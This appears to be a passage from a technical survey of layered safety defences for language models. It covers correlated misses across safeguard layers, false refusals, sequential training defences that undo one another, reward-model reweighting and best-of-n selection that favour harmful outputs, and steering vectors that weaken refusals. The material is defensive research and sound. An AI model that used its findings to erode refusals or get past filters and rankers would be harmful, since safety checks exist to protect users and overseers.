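It is tempting to measure φ for every pair of layers, take the average and work out the joint miss rate of the whole stack. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this cannot work for three or more models, and the proof applies equally to layers. Suppose three layers each miss half of all cases, and every pair jointly misses a quarter. Each pair is exactly independent, with φ = 0. This is consistent with two quite different stacks:

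| Share of cases in which | Stack A | Stack B |
|---|---|---|
| No layer misses | 25% | 0% |
| Exactly one misses | 0% | 75% |
| Exactly two miss | 75% | 0% |
| All three miss | 0% | 25% |

Stack A catches all the harm and Stack B misses a quarter of it, but no measurement of the layers in pairs can distinguish the two stacks. Chen acknowledges that the mathematics is classical.

The ambiguity also arises with less artificial numbers. In the earlier example, inputs were either easy or hard. *Beta-binomial* models let the difficulty vary smoothly, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses one for votes among language-model answers. If such a model has the same miss rates as the earlier example, 10% for each layer and 6.8% for each pair, ten layers jointly miss about 2.9%, twice the original 1.4%.

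The danger is greatest when a few harmful inputs get past every possible layer. Suppose 1% do, perhaps because the harm is in a format that no layer can read. Suppose also that each layer misses 10% of harmful inputs overall, and that the layers miss the other inputs independently. The correlation between any two layers' misses is then only 0.09, but three layers together still miss about 1.1% of harmful inputs, and adding more layers cannot bring this below 1%.

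Chen looked for the same pattern in 67 language models answering questions. The models came from 21 providers and included leading models of June 2026 and much smaller ones. Chen measured the *all-wrong rate*, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. No system that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those questions. The equivalent for a safety stack in which any layer can block is the joint miss rate.

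All 67 models got the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems wrong, a rate of 5.2%. Chen compared this with a standard statistical model in which an answer is right or wrong depending on whether a hidden, bell-curve-distributed score falls above or below a threshold. Fitted to the average correlation between pairs of models, it predicted that all of them would fail on 2.1% of problems. The real rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Using each pair's own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The prediction matched the real rate for random pairs of models, but the gap widened steadily as the groups grew. Chen attributes the gap to a set of questions on which all the models fail together.

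The size of the gap depends heavily on which correlation is used. An earlier version of the analysis used the plain correlation between right and wrong answers, but the model requires the correlation between the hidden scores. That error made the gap look 32-fold. The corrected gap is much smaller but still present.

Other tasks gave different results. In a programming test, all 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 hard problems, or 7.9%. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right, but with four options and dozens of models, at least one is likely to guess correctly. When Chen removed the answer options and gave 79 of these questions to 18 models, all of them were wrong on 10. A monitor that returns only "safe" or "harmful" can also be right by luck, but if it flags at random, it will block harmless requests as well.

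The 5.2% is not an estimate of a safety stack's miss rate, because the counts are small and answering a hard mathematics problem is a different task from recognising a harmful action. The proof about pairs still applies to safety stacks, so measuring the joint miss rate requires running the whole stack on harmful cases and counting the ones that get through.

Counting failures takes many tests when the claimed rate is low. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 4,600 tests in a row without a failure, and one in ten thousand takes about 46,000. Engineers completed a test of the larger size on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. By the same formula, confirming the one in ten billion from the multiplication argument would take about 46 billion tests, which is too many to run. Butler and Finelli, in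 *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments also cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

Redundant layers reduce misses because any one of them can stop a harmful action, but this also means that any one can block a harmless request. If each of n independent layers wrongly blocks a share q of harmless requests, the stack blocks 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ of them. Ten layers at 1% each block 9.6%. Overlap between these errors lowers the total, which would be only 1% if all ten layers blocked the same harmless requests and 10% if no two layers blocked the same one. Ideally, then, layers would miss different harmful cases but wrongly block the same harmless ones.

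The table shows these false refusals alongside the joint miss rates for layers that each miss 10%. The third column uses the earlier example with easy and hard inputs.

| Layers | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses if difficulty varies | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

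The value of the later layers depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful and their difficulty varies as in the table. Going from five layers to ten stops about two more harmful requests but also refuses about 47,000 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if a single miss could kill people, but not for a system that answers cooking questions.

Developers can reduce false refusals by making each layer less sensitive. To keep the total at 1% of harmless requests with ten independent layers, each layer can wrongly block only about 0.1%, and a layer that lenient will usually miss more harmful requests. Developers can also require two layers to agree before blocking a request. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones would then refuse only 0.01% of harmless requests, but they would miss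 19% of harmful ones, because either layer could let a request through. The Claude Code gate has this tradeoff because its slower second stage can overrule the fast filter.

Measuring false refusals one layer at a time can also understate the total. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined such measurements for seven safeguards and estimated that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. They had set each adjustable threshold so that its layer blocked 1% of a collection of general instructions, but that rate did not hold for other harmless prompts. To find out how often a stack will refuse harmless requests, a developer therefore has to test the whole stack on requests like the ones its users will send.

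## Applying several training-time defences one after another

Training-time defences all alter the same weights, so a later one can undo part of an earlier one. A monitor or gate, by contrast, can check a request without changing the other layers.

Developers add training-time defences one after another because the reasons for them arise at different times. A company might train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. Months later, someone might ask the company to remove personal data that the model has memorised, and later still an audit might find that the model favours stereotypes. Retraining from scratch each time would be expensive, so the company updates the existing model. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes post-training as a long series of stages that continues after release, and warns that each stage could weaken the effects of earlier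 ones.

Defences for safety, privacy and fairness each cover a different risk, so the failure of any one is enough to cause harm, and developers need to retest all of them after each update.

### Six defences in 144 ordered pairs

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested how much of one defence survives the next. They used six models with about 1 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and first trained each model on facts about invented authors so that it had identifiable "private" data to forget. They then applied two of these defences in turn:

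| Target | Defence | What the training does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | DPO (direct preference optimisation) | Makes safe responses more likely relative to unsafe ones |
| Safety | CAT (continuous adversarial training) | Teaches the model to respond safely while its numerical input is disturbed |
| Privacy | NPO (negative preference optimisation) | Makes the text to be forgotten less likely |
| Privacy | RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) | Moves the activations for that text towards a random target |
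| Fairness | Unbias | Weakens stereotyped associations |
| Fairness | TV (task-vector editing) | Subtracts a weight change taken from a deliberately biased model |

The second defence always had a different target from the first, so each of the six defences could be followed by four others. This gave 24 ordered pairs per model and 144 in total.

Let S₀ be the risk that the first defence targets, measured before any defence. S₁ is the same risk after the first defence, and S₂ is the risk after the second. The *relative regression rate* is the share of the first defence's gain that the second one reverses:

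RRR = (S₂ − S₁) / (S₀ − S₁)

A rate of 0 means the second defence left the first one's gain unchanged, 1 means it erased that gain, and a negative rate means it reduced the earlier risk further. Meng and colleagues call a pair a *defence conflict* if the rate is positive and the second defence reduced its own target risk.

For example, they applied DPO and then RMU to the smallest Llama model. Safety risk, the share of 404 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, fell from 0.6535 to 0.4670 under DPO and rose to 0.5248 under RMU. The rate is 0.0578 / 0.1865, or 0.31, so RMU reversed almost a third of DPO's gain. When they applied RMU first, DPO strengthened the earlier privacy protection instead:

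| Order | Safety risk at each step | Privacy risk at each step | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, then RMU | 0.6535 → 0.4670 → 0.5248 | 0.7043 → 0.7012 → 0.0657 | 0.310 (safety) |
| RMU, then DPO | 0.6535 → 0.6386 → 0.5553 | 0.7043 → 0.0722 → 0.0358 | −0.058 (privacy) |

The second order has no conflict, but it left the model with a higher safety risk than the first. The rates for the two orders measure different risks, so a developer choosing an order also has to compare the final scores.

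Of the 144 pairs, 57 were conflicts. Conflicts occurred in 30 of the 48 pairs that began with a fairness defence, 18 of the 48 that began with a safety defence and 9 of the 48 that began with a privacy defence. In 81 pairs the second defence reduced the earlier risk further, and in the remaining 6 it made no difference. The same pair could also have different effects on different models. NPO reversed 70% of DPO's safety gain on the smaller Gemma model but added to the gain on the larger one.

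Meng and colleagues trained each pair only once. Another run with a different random seed might turn some small losses into gains, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common conflicts are. In 19 of the 57 conflicts, the second defence reversed less than 5% of the earlier gain. In ten others, it reversed more than half. Seven of those ten applied CAT after a fairness defence, and the other three began with DPO on the smaller Gemma model.

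CAT conflicted with the earlier fairness defence in all 12 pairs where it came second. It also used the highest learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights, at ten times the next highest and 200 times DPO's. The high number of conflicts in fairness-first pairs may therefore be due as much to CAT's large updates as to any special fragility of fairness training. Excluding CAT, 18 of 36 fairness-first pairs conflicted. A drop in general ability doesn't explain the losses, since most models stayed within a few percentage points of their original score on a broad knowledge test.

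### How a later update can reverse an earlier one

Meng and colleagues propose that some later defences push the model's activations back along directions that the earlier defence relied on. They examined this in 11 of the pairs. For each risk, they calculated a direction from the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of text, such as harmful and harmless requests.

They then tested whether a defence relied on its direction. They reset the defended model's activations along that direction to their values before the defence, and left the other components at that point unchanged. If the model's preference for risky text rose, the defence had depended at least partly on the shift they removed. For safety, they measured this preference by comparing the probabilities of opening words that signal compliance and refusal, which takes less computation than generating whole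 answers.

The two defences' shifts were then compared along the first defence's direction. If a is the first shift and b is the second, their product is negative when they point in opposite directions, and the ratio Σab / Σa² measures the second shift relative to the first. At −1, the second shift cancels the first on this measure. The ratio was negative in all eight pairs where the earlier protection weakened and positive in the three where it didn't. On the smallest Llama, it was −1.69 for DPO followed by RMU and 0.39 for the reverse order.

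The ratio's sign was much more informative than its size. The smaller Gemma model lost 70% of DPO's gain at a ratio of only −0.05, while the larger Qwen model lost 4.5% of NPO's gain at −1.32. Movement along these directions is therefore probably not the whole explanation, and Meng and colleagues present it as one possible pathway.

The proposed remedy, *conflict-triggered directional retention*, adds a penalty to the second defence's training. For each example, the penalty grows with max(0, −ab)², so it is zero unless the new shift opposes the old one. The developer needs example inputs for the first risk and a record of the model's activations on them before and after the first defence.

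In six conflicts, the relative regression rate was between 0.045 and 0.697 without the penalty, and zero or below with it. The second defence kept 97% to 101% of the gain it made without the penalty. When RMU followed DPO, for example, the rate fell from 0.310 to −0.053 and RMU kept 99.5% of its gain. This is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism than the matching signs, because preventing the reversal also prevented the loss. But the penalty might help partly by restraining disruptive changes in general. Comparing it with penalties along random directions would help to separate the two explanations.

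In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-weight Llama model for harmlessness and helpfulness, one after the other. They measured each gain by how much more strongly the model preferred the better response than the original model had. Training for helpfulness second erased 23.6% of the harmlessness gain, while the reverse order erased 68.8% of the helpfulness gain. Despite these losses, they found very little opposition between the two rounds' weight changes, which were nearly at right angles to each other. The training signals for the two goals were also nearly at right angles.

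The two findings can both be right. Bhandari and colleagues trained about 84 million parameters, and in a space that large, unrelated updates are usually nearly at right angles to each other. A later update can be nearly at right angles to an earlier one and still move the activations back along one important direction. They also found that training for honesty strengthened an earlier preference for following instructions, and vice versa.

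Earlier training can affect how a model responds to later training, even if ordinary tests don't reveal it beforehand. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two models that behaved similarly after fine-tuning, although one had seen safety-related text at the end of its initial training and the other had seen ordinary web text. The safety-text model refused slightly less often before a round of DPO but more often afterwards, because the same update reduced its refusals more slowly. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training a model through a series of reinforcement-learning stages and concludes that no single order is best for every model.

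### What it costs to preserve earlier training

A simpler remedy is *replay*, in which developers mix old safety examples into the new training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested replay with updates that were not defences. They trained two models on programming, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders. Every order made the models comply with more harmful requests. The compliance rate rose from 52.1% to between 57.9% and 76.2% for a Mistral model, and from 5.8% to between 19.6% and 52.1% for a Llama model. The increases were largest when the science questions came last.

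They then added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. These included harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. One version of replay trained the model to give those responses. Another, called distillation, trained it to reproduce the original model's outputs on the same examples. The Mistral results, averaged over three orders, were:

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
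|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Tasks and supplied responses | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Tasks and both kinds of replay | 7.1% | 60.5% |

The harmless requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones, so the model would refuse fewer ordinary requests than the last column suggests. Distillation preserved the original model's behaviour, including answering about half of the harmful requests. The supplied responses removed nearly all of that compliance but caused many false refusals. Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between the methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the increase in false refusals.

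The experiment also shows why preserving an activation pattern is a poor substitute for testing behaviour. Distillation left the direction associated with refusal almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original (1 means identical). The supplied responses rotated it much further, to 0.718, yet led to far fewer harmful answers. This doesn't contradict the results of conflict-triggered directional retention, a penalty that constrains shifts along a fixed direction, but a developer using it would still need to measure harmful answers and false refusals.

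*OrthAlign* (2025) confines the updates for each goal to a separate set of directions. Its average score for harmlessness and helpfulness was 79.6 when harmlessness came first and 77.3 when it came second. The order made a larger difference to helpfulness alone, which scored 71.1 when harmlessness came first and 61.9 when it came second. The type of training also matters. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), supervised fine-tuning made models substantially more harmful, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers had a negligible effect.

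### One defence can raise another risk

The relative regression rate measures only the risk that the first defence targeted, so it can miss harm that the first defence caused. On the smaller Gemma model, NPO, applied first to reduce privacy risk, raised safety risk from 0.5685 to 0.8078, and DPO then lowered it to 0.6081. The pair's rate is zero because the privacy gain survived, but the model still gave more harmful answers than it did with no defence.

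Researchers had studied such side effects in other kinds of machine learning. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveyed cases in which a defence against one risk changed a model's exposure to others. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) offers a procedure for predicting which defences will clash, and handles three or more by checking them in pairs. For language models, such predictions would need to account for the model and the order in which the defences are applied, since both changed the outcome in *Defenses at Odds*.

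Several of the researchers behind that work had already studied defences applied singly. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) compared 32 defended models with their undefended originals. They made 18 of the defended models by applying six defences to three base models, and took the other 14 from teams that had released them publicly. They used three measures each for safety, fairness and privacy, and tested every defended model on the six measures outside the category its defence targeted. They excluded comparisons where the original risk was close to zero and hardly changed, which left 166 comparisons.

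Of these, 128 (77.1%) showed a statistically significant change. The untargeted risk rose in 83 and fell in 45. Among the models the researchers made, it rose in 42 comparisons and fell in 37, but among the publicly released models it rose in 41 and fell in only 8. Fairness defences performed worst in the controlled group, raising a privacy risk in 14 of 17 comparisons, whereas privacy defences raised a fairness risk in 5 of 15.

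The significance tests used five runs of each model with different random seeds for generating text. They show that a change was larger than the ordinary variation in a model's answers, but not that retraining the defence would reproduce it. To check whether any similar amount of training would have the same effect, the researchers took four cases where a defence had raised another risk and trained the original model on school mathematics, matching the number of steps and the learning rate. NPO had increased one model's compliance with harmful instructions by 35.2%, while the mathematics training reduced it by 5.8%. In another case, task-vector editing increased compliance by 56.3% and the mathematics training increased it by 19.9%, so the general effects of training might account for part of the increase from task-vector editing.

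A weak test can miss the damage a defence does. One publicly released Mistral model, trained to unlearn harmful behaviour, refused direct requests for private information as often as the original did. But it leaked 60.1% more than the original when researchers tried to extract email addresses from its training data, and its agreement with stereotyped statements rose by 155.5%.

In seven cases, the researchers looked for neurons, single units in the model's calculation, that affected both the targeted and the untargeted risk. They found some that lowered one risk while raising the other. In five cases where the untargeted risk had risen, they repeated the defence training with the weights of 52 to 165 such neurons frozen. Freezing them offset between 35% and 196% of the increase (above 100%, the risk fell below its original level), and the defences still met their targets. As with the penalty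 on activations, the researchers tested the method only on cases they had selected for close analysis.

Side effects also occur within a single category of risk. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried to reduce bias about race, religion, gender or profession in ten models. A combined score for fairness and coherence improved significantly on the targeted kind of bias in 20.6% of 160 experiments, but worsened significantly in 31.5% of the comparisons on other kinds. Only one of their four methods changed the weights. Two others altered activations at run time, which can also weaken a model's trained refusals.

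## Biasing generation on top of trained preferences

Biasing a trained model's output takes fewer resources than another round of training and is easy to switch off, but it can make the model's failure rate differ from the one testers measured beforehand. For some kinds of bias, developers can use a short calculation to find an upper limit on how far the rate can rise. They can't calculate such a limit in advance for activation steering, so they have to measure its effect.

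### How the two scores add up

Preference training usually has two aims. It raises a *reward* r(y), a score that estimates how good a response y is, and it penalises the model for drifting from where it started. The usual penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses that the new model writes. Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability of writing y, π(y) is the new model's, and the logarithm is natural. Training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, so a small β lets the model drift further. The ideal solution, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, restate it, is:

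π₁(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For any model π, the quantity that training maximises equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π₁). Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π₁. Real training only approximates this maximum.

Now suppose the developer reweights the trained model's responses with a second score s at strength λ. Writing ∝ for "proportional to", the result is:

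π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) exp(λs(y)) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β + λs(y))

The two scores add in the exponent, so the two layers behave like one layer with a combined score. Errors that the scores share also add. If both scores overrate some kind of harmful response by e, its exponent is too high by e/β + λe.

In an extreme case, the second score is the same as the first. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) describes a method that multiplies the original model's probabilities, π₀, by (π₁/π₀)^λ, where π₁ is the probabilities of the model trained with penalty β. This gives the model that training with a penalty of β/λ would have produced, so λ = 2 has the same effect as halving the penalty. A developer can try many penalties without retraining, but the method adds no new information about which responses are good.

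A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose 50% of the original model's responses are unsafe, 49% are safe, and 1% are harmful but wrongly scored as excellent. The scorer weights these three types 1, 9 and 30. One pass multiplies each share by its weight, giving 0.5, 4.41 and 0.3, then divides by the total of 5.21 to get the new shares. The last two columns show the shares after a second pass, either with the same scorer or with one that gives the third type a weight of 1.

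| Type of response | Original model | One pass | Same scorer again | Different second scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 50% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Safe | 49% | 84.6% | 80.7% | 98.0% |
| Harmful but rated best | 1% | 5.8% | 18.3% | 0.7% |
| All bad responses | 51% | 15.4% | 19.3% | 2.0% |

When the scorer was repeated, the share of plainly unsafe responses fell from 9.6% to 1.0%, but the total share of bad responses rose, and a third pass would bring it to 43%. A developer who counted only plainly unsafe responses would think the repetition had worked very well. The lowest total this scorer can reach is about 13.5%, at a strength roughly a third greater than a single pass. The second scorer does much better because it makes a different mistake, just as redundant layers do better when different cases are hard for each layer.

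Developers can also train the model for the procedure that will run at generation. *InfAlign* (2024) shows that when a developer knows this procedure in advance, ordinary preference training with a suitably transformed reward gives the best result. The method beat other training methods by 3 to 8% in win rate, or how often a model's answers beat the original model's after both have gone through the procedure. The method corrects for optimizing the reward too much or too little, but not for a reward that rates harmful responses as excellent.

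### Which bounds survive reweighting

Giving training and generation each a small KL budget does not limit the total change, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct distance is never longer than a detour. Suppose a model gives a harmful response once in a million attempts. Training raises this to 1%, and biasing generation raises it to 20%. The KL divergence is 0.08 for the first step and 0.43 for the second, but 2.26 from start to finish. With other probabilities, two steps just as small can produce a total of any size.

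The first step made harm ten thousand times more common with a KL divergence of only 0.08. KL budgets in general have this weakness, because KL divergence is an average over responses and a large relative change in the probability of a rare response barely affects it.

A limit on the largest change works better. If log(π₂(y)/π₁(y)) is at most D for every response y, then biasing makes each response at most exp(D) times as likely as before. The failure rate is the total probability of the harmful responses, so it also grows by at most a factor of exp(D). These limits do combine, because two steps with limits D₁ and D₂ have a joint limit of D₁ + D₂. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses the same bound to limit how often a model reproduces a protected work, by comparing the model with one that never saw the work. The paper gets a similar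 bound from KL divergence only by assuming that the log ratio stays close to its average on nearly all responses, and by allowing some extra probability for the exceptions.

For reweighting, exp(D) is the largest weight divided by the average weight. In the example, the average weight on the first pass is 5.21, so no type of response can become more than 30/5.21, or 5.8, times as common. The flawed type reaches this limit, going from 1% to 5.8%. If the developer knows only that the weights range from 1 to 30, the limit they can guarantee is a factor of 30. This is useful if the trained model fails once in 10,000 responses, since the biased model then fails at most 0.3% of the time. If the trained model already fails 15% of the time, 30 times that rate is over 100%, so the limit rules nothing out.

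The limit weakens quickly when software biases one token at a time. If the bias can make each token at most 5% more likely, it can make a 200-token response up to 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times more likely. A small bias on each token can therefore leave a developer with no useful guarantee for the whole response.

Resampling can also raise the failure rate only by a limited factor. Suppose software generates responses until a filter accepts one, and the filter accepts a fraction *a* of the model's responses. The software never returns rejected responses, and each accepted response becomes 1/*a* times as likely, so the failure rate rises by a factor of at most 1/*a*. If the trained model fails 0.1% of the time and the filter accepts 20% of responses, the final failure rate is at most 0.5%. It reaches 0.5% only if the filter accepts every failure, which a strict filter might do if it rejected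 safe answers for their style. A system that declines to answer after a rejection, instead of trying again, cannot produce more harmful answers than it would with no filter.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to set a limit on the ratio from the level of risk a developer will accept. The developer starts with a model known to be safe enough, records its actions and notes which ones broke a rule. A newer model may then depart from the safe one, but only up to a maximum ratio. To estimate the risk at each candidate maximum, the method reweights the old records by how much more or less likely each action would now be. It tries the candidates from lowest to highest and keeps the last one before the estimated risk, plus a margin for limited data, exceeds the developer's limit. Rejection sampling, a form of resampling, then enforces that maximum without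 retraining.

The guarantee covers the average rate of rule-breaking and assumes that the requests or conditions the model meets do not change. In an experiment on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit on risk improved the results because the system ran fewer tests on designs that could not work. But the method needs a safe model to start from and records produced by that model.

### Choosing the best of several responses

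*Best-of-n* selection generates n responses, scores each one and returns the highest. Let F(y) be the probability that a random response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Beirami and colleagues give the probability of returning y, assuming no ties, as F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. This is at most n times the original probability, so best-of-n multiplies any failure rate by at most n. The bound also follows more directly, because best-of-n can return a harmful response only if at least one of the n responses is harmful, and the probability of that is at most n times the probability that a single response is harmful.

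Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, though researchers often quote it as the exact value. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

In the earlier example, best-of-n returns a plainly unsafe response only if all n are unsafe, and it returns the flawed type whenever one appears. On the original model, the share of bad responses is lowest at n = 6, at 7.4%, and reaches 63% at n = 100. If the developer first trains the model with one pass of the same scorer and then keeps n = 6, the flawed type starts at 5.8% instead of 1%, so best-of-6 returns it 30% of the time. That is about four times the share of bad responses with selection alone and twice the share with training alone. A value of n that suits the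 original model can be far too high for the trained one.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, observed the same rise and fall in practice. On school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as n grew, while the reward model's scores kept rising. They prove that best-of-n eventually declines in this way whenever the reward model misjudges certain responses. Their alternative limits how strongly the procedure can favor a few high-scoring responses, and its performance does not decline as n grows.

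Many systems filter the candidates for safety before ranking them. The chosen response may still be unsafe, because the ranker can favour exactly the unsafe responses the filter missed, as Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They generated 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 adversarial prompts, filtered them with the safety classifier Llama Guard, and ranked the rest with a reward model called Beaver. A separate classifier judged the top-ranked responses.

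With one candidate per prompt, 9.1% of the responses that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 candidates, the system returned an unsafe response 13.4% of the time. In 11.7% of outcomes at 256 candidates, a safe response was available but an unsafe one outranked it. In only 1.6% was every response that passed unsafe, so exposure to more unsafe candidates doesn't by itself explain the increase. Replacing the Beaver reward model with Skywork, with everything else unchanged, reduced the unsafe share to 6.8%. This replacement is the experimental counterpart of adding a scorer with different errors.

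Wachi and colleagues also bound how much any selection method can change the share of unsafe responses. Let κ be the unsafe share among responses that pass the filter, and let C be the average ratio of a response's final probability to its probability just after filtering, over the responses the system returns. The final unsafe share differs from κ by at most √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)). If κ is 1% and C is 2, the unsafe share can reach about 11%. Limiting the *largest* ratio to 2 would cap it at 2%, so limiting the average is again a much weaker safeguard.

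The paper's own method controls C, but with Skywork, 8.7% of the responses it returned were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for best-of-256. Limiting the damage from a bad ranker also limits the benefit of a good one. The experiment generated all candidates independently, so its results may not carry over to agents that use earlier scores to decide what to try next.

### Filtering only the risky tokens

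Best-of-n selects among complete responses. A developer can act earlier by estimating, after each token, the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues as usual. This probability is the *value* V of the partial response. *Controlled decoding*, an established method, multiplies each next token's probability by exp(λV), so it changes almost every response a little, including those that would have been safe anyway.

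*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the multiplication with a threshold. The method allows only tokens whose value is at least c and keeps their relative probabilities unchanged. If V is exact, the filtered model is at least as safe as the original on every prompt, because removing the tokens with the lowest chance of a safe ending cannot lower the average chance.

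The threshold also limits how often the method interferes with safe responses. Take a prompt that the model answers safely with probability p. Of the runs in which V ever falls below c, less than a share c end safely, so each such safe run comes with at least (1 − c)/c unsafe ones. But unsafe runs make up only 1 − p of the total. The share of safe responses that the filter would change is therefore at most:

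[c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p]

For p = 0.9, this is 11% at a threshold of 0.5 and 2.8% at a threshold of 0.2.

In practice a small network estimates V from the model's activations, and its errors can break both guarantees. Einbinder and colleagues restore the second guarantee by choosing c on a separate set of safe responses so that the filter changes no more than a stated share of them. Estimation errors should also affect a threshold less than a multiplication. When λ is 10, errors of up to 0.1 in V can move as much as 46% of the next token's probability under multiplication, but they don't affect the threshold unless some token's value lies within 0.1 of c. This advantage disappears if many values lie close to c. The software also tries only a limited number of tokens at each step, and if they all fall below the threshold, it uses the one with the highest value.

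A test on three sets of prompts gave these shares of harmless responses:

| Prompts | No intervention | Controlled decoding | Value filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

The standard errors are about two to three percentage points, so the filter's advantage over controlled decoding is clear only on PKU-SafeRLHF. When the researchers added noise to the value estimates, the filter remained ahead in nearly every comparison.

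Two details weaken these results. To match the two methods, Einbinder and colleagues set the allowed share of changed safe responses to 45%, 85% and 65% for the three sets, so the gains in the table came from a filter that intervened often. A changed response can still be helpful, so changing it loses less than refusing, but the word "selective" suggests a filter that intervenes less. The same language model also labelled the training data for the value estimator and judged the final responses. If that model mistakes a harmful response for a safe one, the filter will probably let the response through and the test will count it as a success.

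### When harmless steering weakens refusals

In the simplest case of activation steering, the developer adds αv to the activations h just before the model's last step, which computes a score u(t)·h for each token t using a learned vector u(t). This multiplies each token's probability by exp(α u(t)·v), before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. It is the exponential reweighting from the start of the section, but with u(t)·v as the score, which nobody wrote down or checked. Developers usually add αv much earlier, and the later calculations change its effect in ways that are hard to predict.

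A vector built for a harmless purpose can therefore also affect refusals. In *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026), researchers built two such vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. One made the models write in JSON, a format that other programs can read, and the other made them refuse fewer harmless requests. Both had the intended effect. For instance, the share of valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% in Llama-2, and Gemma's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%.

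The researchers then sent the models 400 undisguised harmful requests. The JSON vector raised the share that Llama-2 answered harmfully from 0% to 11.5%, and the compliance vector raised Llama-3's from 2% to 38.5%. Under one automated attack, Llama-2's rate rose from 77% to about 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The JSON result is more surprising, because that vector had no obvious connection with safety, while the compliance vector was meant to suppress refusals.

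Xiong and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the opening words of the response. The steered and unsteered models' probabilities differed most for the first few tokens, and the difference then dropped quickly. A model that refuses usually does so at once, and its later words follow from that opening. A vector that makes another opening more likely, such as the bracket that starts a JSON record, can therefore remove the refusal without changing much else.

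The geometry of the activations helps predict which vectors do this. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion weights towards traits such as flattery, openness and self-awareness. They also computed each model's *refusal direction*, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Steering raised the success rate of simple attacks by up to 57 percentage points in some cases and lowered it by up to 50 in others. Without an attack, the change was typically below 15 points.

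Attacks succeeded more often when a vector pointed against the refusal direction and less often when it pointed along it. In the five models with at least 7 billion weights, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors under one type of attack. It explained almost none in the smallest model. Vectors that strongly reinforced refusal also made models refuse more harmless requests. A developer can compute the overlap before deployment, so it is an easy way to decide which vectors need the most testing.

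### Repairing a steering vector

Overlap with the refusal direction helps predict the damage, but removing it repairs little. When Li and colleagues subtracted the part of v that lies along the refusal direction, the average change in attack success fell by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. This may be because refusal depends on several directions, and later calculations may also recreate the subtracted part.

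Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn which direction to remove instead of assuming it. Their procedure looks for a direction whose removal brings the steered model's refusals of harmful requests back to at least the unsteered level. It has to meet two conditions as well. The repaired vector must still produce nearly the same intended behaviour, and it must not add refusals of harmless requests. They tested vectors for three traits on three models, with one unmodified set of harmful requests and six kinds of attack. The average share of harmful requests that succeeded was:

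| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
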